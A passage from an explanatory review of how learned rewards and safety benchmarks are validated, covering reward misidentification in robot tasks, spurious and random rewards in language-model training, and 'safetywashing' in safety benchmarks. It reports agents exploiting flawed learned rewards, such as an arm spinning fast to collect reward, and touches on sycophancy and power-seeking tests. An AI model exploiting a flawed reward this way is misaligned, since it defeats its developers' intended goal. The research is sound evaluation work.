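A good plot doesn't show that the reward is right either, because anything that grows with skill will correlate with the true return over a learner's checkpoints. Here is an invented example with five checkpoints of a Hopper, graded by distance:

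| Checkpoint | Steps survived | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.4 m |
| 2 | 200 | 1.0 m |
| 3 | 400 | 2.4 m |
| 4 | 700 | 5.6 m |
| 5 | 1,000 | 9.6 m |

Suppose the learned reward is +1 per step, so the predicted return is the number of steps. This return doesn't measure distance, but its correlation with distance is 0.99, and it orders all ten pairs of checkpoints correctly. Adding a sixth robot that stands still for 1,000 steps lowers the correlation to 0.54. If the sixth robot instead hops 9.6 metres backward, the correlation is about zero.

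The D-REX plots include recordings of noisy copies of the demonstrator and of PPO agents that had trained for longer on the true reward. Brown and colleagues found fairly strong correlations on most tasks. But these recordings are unlikely to include many robots like the sixth one, because noise and further training probably both change survival and progress together. The correlations in *Similarity as Reward Alignment* also depend on which recordings are used.

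An agent that does nothing is easy to add to such a plot. Brown, Coleman and colleagues used one in 2020 when they checked learned Atari rewards with a Bayesian method. Such methods keep many reward functions that fit the rankings, so each policy gets a range of predicted returns instead of a single number. In a game that never ends, an idle agent could have a high average prediction because small positive rewards add up. But if the rankings contain little information about idleness, the reward functions will disagree about it, and researchers can see from the low end of the range that the high average may be wrong. This would help catch the problem that D-REX's demonstrations of inactivity were meant to fix.

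### Attention maps

An attention map shows which parts of the screen affect the learned reward. For both T-REX and D-REX, the researchers made these maps by covering a 3×3-pixel square with the background colour, measuring how much the predicted reward changed, and repeating this across the screen. They also searched their recordings for the screens with the highest and lowest learned rewards.

The D-REX paper cites these maps as evidence that its rewards do more than favour long episodes. The maps rule out a constant reward, which would produce a blank map. But the paper's main example is Seaquest, where the learned reward was lowest just before an enemy hit the submarine and highest when no threat was nearby. An agent needs to avoid collisions to survive, whatever its goal. A map that responded to divers or successful shots would be better evidence that the network had learned how to score.

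In several other games, the highest-reward screens might simply be from late in the game. In Breakout, they showed a wall with many bricks missing, and the lowest-reward screens showed a complete wall. In Enduro, D-REX's highest-reward screen showed the car entering a new section of the track, where the lighting changes. T-REX's showed the car passing another car, which is closer to the task, but the reward also depended on the odometer, which the researchers had evidently not hidden.

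The Space Invaders results are more encouraging. T-REX's reward was highest when all the aliens were gone and the player's protective barriers were intact, which none of the demonstrations had achieved. But the lowest-reward screen came from the very start of the game, so the network might have learned partly to detect progress through it. In Q\*bert, the researchers couldn't clearly interpret the maps.

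These maps show the size of each change but not its direction, so an enemy might stand out because the reward network gives higher reward for shooting it or for avoiding it. The maps also lack a comparison with a control, such as a network trained on shuffled rankings. If that network produced similar maps, the original maps would be poor evidence about the demonstrator's goal.

### Accurate predictions and bad behaviour

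Another check is whether the learned reward predicts preferences it wasn't trained on. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) showed that a reward can pass this check and still train a useless agent.

The researchers used three tasks. In Reacher, a robot arm has to touch a target. In the other two, a robot has to feed a patient or scratch an itch on the patient's arm. The researchers started with a policy trained on the true reward and made it act at random between 0% and 100% of the time. They then used the true reward to compare every pair of 324 recordings of its behavior, which gave 52,326 comparisons.

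| Task | Preferences predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Tien and colleagues tested whether the reward or the training was at fault by using the learned reward to score both the agent trained on it and the agent trained on the true reward. In Reacher, the first agent scored 45.0 and the second only 3.4, although the second was much better at the task. The training algorithm had therefore found behaviour that scored highly under the learned reward, and the reward itself was wrong. The same was true of the other two tasks.

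The Reacher agent folded its arm and spun very fast. In the training data, states with high reward also had slightly higher velocity, and the reward network had learned to give a small reward for speed. This hardly affected the network's predictions on ordinary recordings, but an agent could collect a lot of reward by spinning much faster than any recorded robot. In a running task, a similar mistake might have raised the true score.

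Tien and colleagues identified this cause with a more informative map, which shows whether increasing each input would raise or lower the reward. They compared it with how widely each input varied as the agent acted. Removing joint angles, velocities and other irrelevant inputs greatly improved the result in Reacher but didn't help with feeding, where the network had misused a relevant input. Most recordings showed the spoon approaching from in front of the patient, so the network learned to reward movement in that direction, even when the spoon went past the mouth and behind the head.

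HalfCheetah was easier. With 780 comparisons, the learned reward again gave the worse agent a higher return. With 52,326, it correctly gave the agent trained on the true reward a much higher return than the agent trained on the learned reward (816 against 191). The latter agent still did poorly, but this time the researchers blamed the training algorithm. They think the learned reward was better because the task is simple, since the true reward depends almost entirely on forward velocity, which the network receives as an input. A method that recovers this reward may still fail on tasks where the goal is harder to infer from the inputs.

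Tien and colleagues also tried collecting recordings from checkpoints of an improving learner, as T-REX does, and found that adding noise to a good policy worked as well or better.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this problem reward confusion. It resembles the CoinRun failure, except that the CoinRun agents had trained on the correct reward.

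One possible remedy is to collect new comparisons as the agent improves, so that someone sees the spinning arm and marks it down. Freire and colleagues describe one way this can fail. If the network wrongly gives a good state a low reward, the agent learns to avoid that state, and few later comparisons include it. In their small diagnostic tasks, the most stable results came from making the agent act at random 10% of the time while collecting clips.

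### Measuring the distance between two rewards

A benchmark's true reward is available for grading, so a researcher can compare the learned reward with it directly. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced a distance for this purpose called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison).

EPIC has three steps:

1. Choose a sample of transitions, each consisting of a state s, an action a and the next state s′.
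2. Correct both reward functions for shaping, the kind of added reward that cancels over an episode.
3. Calculate the correlation ρ between the two corrected rewards over the sample, and convert it to a distance.

The corrected reward for a transition is

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where the capital letters stand for randomly drawn states and actions, and E is the average over those draws. If shaping adds γΦ(s′) to the reward, the first term in the brackets subtracts it again. The second term does the same for −Φ(s), and the third removes what is left over. The distance is then

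√((1 − ρ)/2)

which is 0 if the corrected rewards always rise and fall in proportion and 1 if they are exact opposites.

EPIC can detect differences between rewards that do not show in an agent's behaviour. In a small grid world, Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards that have the same optimal policy when every move succeeds. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, because the best routes differ when the agent sometimes slips.

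Gleave and colleagues also proved that a small distance limits how much an agent can lose by following the wrong reward, even in an environment with different dynamics:

loss in true return ≤ 16K‖R‖ × distance / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R‖ measures the size of the true reward, and K is larger when the sample gives little weight to transitions that the optimal policies make. This limit can be very loose. With γ = 0.99, it is 1,600K‖R‖ times the distance.

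EPIC gives no credit to a reward of +1 per step, even though that reward fitted the invented Hopper plot almost perfectly. The correction turns any constant reward into zero everywhere, and a reward that never varies has no correlation with the true reward.

But the same correction hides a problem when episodes can end early. Subtracting 10 from the Hopper's true reward at every step leaves the EPIC distance at zero, even though an agent trained on the altered reward would do best by falling over immediately. Gleave and colleagues' theory assumes that episodes never end, so EPIC is reliable for the Hopper only if training episodes have a fixed length.

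### Which states the sample contains

A reward for some other generic skill can still look good to EPIC if the sample is too narrow. Take a HalfCheetah reward that pays for speed in either direction, and ignore the control cost. If every sampled robot runs forward, this reward is identical to the true one and the distance is zero. If the sample contains equal amounts of forward and backward running at the same speeds, the correlation is zero and the distance is about 0.71. (This treats velocity as a property of the state the robot reaches. For rewards of that kind, as *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows, the correction only subtracts a constant, so EPIC reduces to an ordinary correlation.)

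Gleave and colleagues tested how much the measure depends on the sample of transitions, using a maze where the agent has to go around a wall to reach a goal. They took transitions from random behaviour, from an expert and from a mixture of the two. They also designed a reward called Mirage to make the measure give a misleading result. Mirage matches the true reward everywhere except near one rarely visited place, where it is higher than at the goal. The last two columns show the true return of new agents trained on each reward in the original maze and in a version with the wall moved, averaged over nine runs.

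| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

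AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning), a relative of GAIL, is meant to produce a reusable reward as well as an agent. The distances correctly indicated problems with the learned rewards on all three samples. Mirage looked almost perfect on random behaviour and on expert behaviour, and only the mixture revealed its flaw. Expert behaviour alone is a particularly poor sample because it stays close to the route to the goal.

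Tien and colleagues found the same weakness without designing a reward to cause it. They compared two sizes of reward network on the feeding task. On the recordings used to learn the reward, the larger network was closer to the true reward (a distance of 0.21 against 0.23). On the states that trained agents visited, it was farther away (0.71 against 0.60). A researcher's choice of network would therefore have depended on the sample used.

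EPIC's correction also evaluates the reward on transitions that are impossible in the environment, where a neural network's output may be arbitrary. In 2022, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues introduced a successor, DARD, that takes the environment's dynamics into account. Tien and colleagues suggested DARD as an alternative but did not test it.

### Retraining in a changed environment

If a learned reward represents the goal, it should still work when the old behaviour no longer does. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) tested AIRL this way by learning a reward in one environment, changing the environment, and training a new agent on the same reward.

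In the maze, the wall was moved so that the agent had to go around the other side. Only AIRL with a reward based on states alone consistently reached the goal. A reward that also depended on actions favoured the original route, which was now blocked. In the other test, two of the Ant's legs were disabled. A GAIL-trained policy reused without retraining scored −29.9 in the maze and −58.8 on the disabled Ant, so the old behaviour was not enough in either case.

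Later attempts to repeat these results have had mixed success. In Gleave and colleagues' maze experiment, both versions of AIRL learned rewards that failed even in the original maze. The agents that had trained alongside the rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1 there, about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. New agents trained on the same rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7. The rewards seem to have been reasonable only in the places the original agents visited. Someone who reported only the original agents' scores would have concluded that AIRL had learned the goal.

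*f-IRL* (2020) reran AIRL on the disabled Ant and could not match its published performance, although f-IRL's own method taught the robot to crawl forward using the disabled legs as supports. In *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a variant of AIRL failed to relearn walking on the altered robot. The paper notes that the original experiment also shortened two legs and lengthened the other two, which may have made relearning easier. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds an Ant with legs twice the normal length and tests a policy copied from the expert directly on the new body. This is a useful control because it shows how far the old skill gets without new learning.

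The Ant tests check whether a reward is tied to one way of walking. According to *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the robot with disabled front legs can't move sideways, so it has to change its gait to go forward. A reward that favored the original leg movements would fail. But the task is still to run forward, so a reward that ignored direction could pass by luck. The maze is more demanding because the agent has to reach a particular place, and general skill at moving doesn't determine where to stop.

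A better test for the Hopper would remove the need for the generic skill. A researcher could attach the robot's torso to a rail that holds it upright but lets it slide in either direction, and train a new agent on the learned reward. The agent would then have a reason to hop if the reward were for moving forward, but not if it were only for balance.

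## The same question in the training and testing of language models

A language model has many generic skills before it is trained with rewards. Developers first train it to predict text, a stage called pretraining, after which it can often calculate, write code and follow a format. If its score rises after further training, the reward may have taught it something new, or the training may only have brought out an existing ability. Researchers have used wrong-reward controls to find out which. Similarly, a better score on a safety test may only mean that the model is more capable.

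### Rewards that ignore the answer

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on problems whose answers software can check. The model writes several answers to each problem and receives 1 for each correct answer and 0 for the others. A common training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), converts each reward into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation in the group

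If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an openly available model specialised in mathematics, with the correct reward and four substitutes. They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, where it scored 49.4% before training.

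| Reward | What earns 1 point | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The right answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The answer that the original model gave most often in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | A wrong answer that the original model gave most often | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer inside the requested box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin toss raised this model's score 74% as much as rewarding correct answers did, so a new reward that raised it by 25 points would beat the coin-toss control by less than 4 points.

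The random reward is the cleanest control in the table because it doesn't depend on what the model writes. The format reward trains the model to follow an instruction. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong answers are close to the right ones, so the incorrect reward may also be partly informative.

On AIME 2025, a competition whose questions postdate the models' training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points. Random, incorrect and format rewards also brought little improvement in the Llama and OLMo model families, and sometimes made them worse. Shao and colleagues then tried two published methods that need few or no correct answers. Both matched training with correct rewards on Qwen models, but often brought no gain on other families.

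### Why a coin toss can raise the score

Shao and colleagues' explanation is that training strengthens useful habits from pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code while solving a problem, although it can't run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers included code, and those answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%.

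Making the model begin each answer with a sentence about using Python raised its score by 15 points without any training. The same sentence cut Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%, so using Python helps only a model that is good at it.

Random rewards give an average advantage of zero whatever the model writes, so it is less obvious why they would strengthen a habit. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one round of updates can raise the probability of a token (a word or part of a word). In an example from *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the limit is 20%, so a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise only to 0.6. A token at 0.85 has a limit of 1.02, which it cannot reach because probabilities stop at 1. Clipping therefore restrains the model's most likely choices less than its others. When Shao and colleagues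 turned clipping off, random rewards no longer improved performance reliably, although some runs still improved by chance.

Wu and colleagues instead suggest that the model had seen the test questions during pretraining. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct final answer in 53.6%. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen completed none of the problems on LiveMathBench, a newer test.

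Wu and colleagues then trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems, which it couldn't have memorised. Correct rewards led to steady improvement, random ones made training unstable, and reversed ones quickly ruined performance. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that spurious rewards make the model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. The paper traces the retrieval to particular layers of the network, where the researchers could strengthen or weaken it.

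The evidence of memorisation on MATH-500 is strong. The arithmetic experiment is weaker evidence against Shao and colleagues' explanation, because the model may have no better habit to switch to on long calculations. The correct reward in that experiment also gave partial credit for close answers, so it carried more information than a right-or-wrong signal.

Part of the gain may also come from testing the original model badly. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results. Most had reported starting scores that were much too low, and in quite a few cases the trained model did worse than the properly tested original. In Wu and colleagues' replication, much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain only brought it up to the score the original model already achieved without the standard chat template.

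Shao and colleagues replied that their results hold across several prompts. But their follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that meaningless placeholder text as the prompt raised the model's performance by 19.4% without any training. A fair comparison for a model trained on a new reward therefore includes both the original model with its best prompt and a model trained on random rewards.

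### Replications with other models

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both the clipping and the memorisation explanations. They calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to be a useful learning signal, and they report gains from random rewards in the Llama and QwQ families. The Llama result is more informative because QwQ comes from the same developer as Qwen. In their account, a stronger model gives fewer wrong answers, so random rewards reinforce fewer mistakes. They also cite a study by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards did not consistently help and sometimes did harm.

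Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested whether the quality of the answers alone could explain the gains. They trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B on identical answers with identical random rewards, 16 times for each combination. One checkpoint came from the end of pretraining and the other from slightly later, after the model had begun training on a more selective mixture of data. Scores are percentages, and gains are in percentage points.

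| Who wrote the answers | Who trained on them | Starting score | Best final score | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5 | 9.5 | 0.6 |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5 | 80.0 | 4.5 |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5 | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Later checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5 | 57.0 | 13.7 |

The later checkpoint gained more from the same material, so the quality of the answers can't be the only reason for the gains. Mao and colleagues attribute the difference to abilities that the later checkpoint had but did not yet use reliably. They also found gains on synthetic problems, which memorising test questions can't fully explain.

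The 80% score mostly reflects one run. An average gain of 4.5 points over 16 runs is 72 points in total, and the best run accounts for 66.5 of them. The other 15 gained about 0.4 points each on average. Reporting the best of three training runs, as Brown and colleagues did, would sometimes make a lucky run like this the main result. The average gain of 13.7 points in the last row is better evidence that random rewards can help.

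In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the maths questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. After training with random rewards, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, every score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The instruction was apparently enough to make the model practise writing solutions, even without real problems or information about correct answers.

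According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, the question remains open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. A random-reward run is a useful control under any of these explanations, so a researcher evaluating a new reward doesn't need to settle the question. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends such runs "as diagnostic controls".

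The results may not apply to much larger training runs. In Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, one of Shao's co-authors argues that academic experiments use far less computing power than leading companies do, and that larger-scale reinforcement learning should teach models new behaviour.

### Where the likeness to robots and games ends

The Hopper had to learn to balance, and a constant reward could teach it because falling ended the episode. RLVR doesn't reward survival in this way, since each answer gets a single reward at the end, regardless of its length. Under GRPO, a constant reward teaches a language model nothing, because every answer in the group has an advantage of zero. The experiments that replaced the rewards in recorded robot data are a closer parallel, because there, as in RLVR, the competence existed before training began.

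The random-reward experiments show how much a score can improve without information about the intended task. They don't test whether a method can infer that task, because RLVR doesn't have to infer it when software checks the answers directly.

### Safety scores that follow capability

Safety benchmarks can have a similar problem even when nobody is training a model. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether models that score well on safety tests are simply the more capable ones. They used three steps:

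1. Test 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and language.
2. Combine the results into one capability score, using the weighted sum along which the models differ most (the first principal component). This captured about 71% of the variation between the models.
3. Rank the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

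A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means they are reversed. Ren and colleagues arranged all the safety scores so that higher meant safer.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
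| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, also used in research on supervision | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Discrimination in decisions such as loan approvals | 0.33 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Social bias when the facts don't settle the answer | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Power-seeking and harmful behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

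The first five safety benchmarks correlated with capability at least as strongly as the capability benchmarks correlated with one another (0.68 on average). A developer could raise these scores by training a larger model and present the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

The choice of metric can matter as much as the property being measured. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. The Brier score, which reflects accuracy as well as calibration, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while another calibration measure, the root mean square calibration error, had a correlation of only 0.20. Ren and colleagues consider the Brier score potentially useful for comparing calibration techniques on a single model, but highly misleading for comparing different models.

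### What a correlation leaves open

A property can be worth measuring even if it improves with capability. People who rely on a model benefit when it repeats fewer misconceptions, whatever caused the improvement. Ren and colleagues also discuss the argument that alignment deserves attention because of goal misgeneralization, the problem seen in CoinRun, even if alignment has so far improved along with capability. They reply that current benchmarks don't capture such cases. This is a good criticism of the benchmarks, but it doesn't make the property unimportant. A high correlation with capability is a reason to seek further evidence before crediting a better score to safety work.

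The correlation also doesn't show that capability caused the better score. Developers with more computing power might do more safety training, so capability and the score would improve together, as balance and distance do in a learner's checkpoints. A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good either, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A test that gave random scores would have a correlation near zero.

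The sycophancy result differs from the robot benchmarks because more capable models tended to score worse. Capability still predicted the ranking fairly well, but greater capability would be unlikely to explain an improvement in the score.

These figures describe models from 2024 and earlier, such as Llama-3 70B, which are now well behind newer models. Later studies found less consistent results. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared model rankings across 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks for the same capability usually agreed, but those for refusal, safety detection and bias often had correlations near or below zero. The study doesn't conclude that the safety tests are badly made, since a concept such as bias may have several distinct parts.

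*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reanalysed Ren and colleagues' data and found that many of the safety benchmarks that correlated only weakly with capability also correlated little with each other, apart from three tests of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Removing the influence of capability therefore doesn't leave a single quality that could be called safety.

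Small samples can also mislead. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined tests for AI agents, which act through software tools. With seven models, safety on one test appeared to come at the expense of performance on another (a correlation of −0.64), but the correlation was 0.02 when 18 models were included.

*PropensityBench* (2025) measured models' tendency towards dangerous behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity and found that this tendency correlated only weakly with general capability. Its measure of capability was the ratings from LMArena, a site where users compare models' answers and vote. In Ren and colleagues' data, an earlier version of those ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with the capability score, so they are an imperfect substitute for that score.

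To test a safety method, researchers could train two copies of a model, one with the method and one with an equal amount of ordinary training, and measure the safety and capability of each. If the first copy were less sycophantic than the second but equally capable, general capability would not explain the difference.
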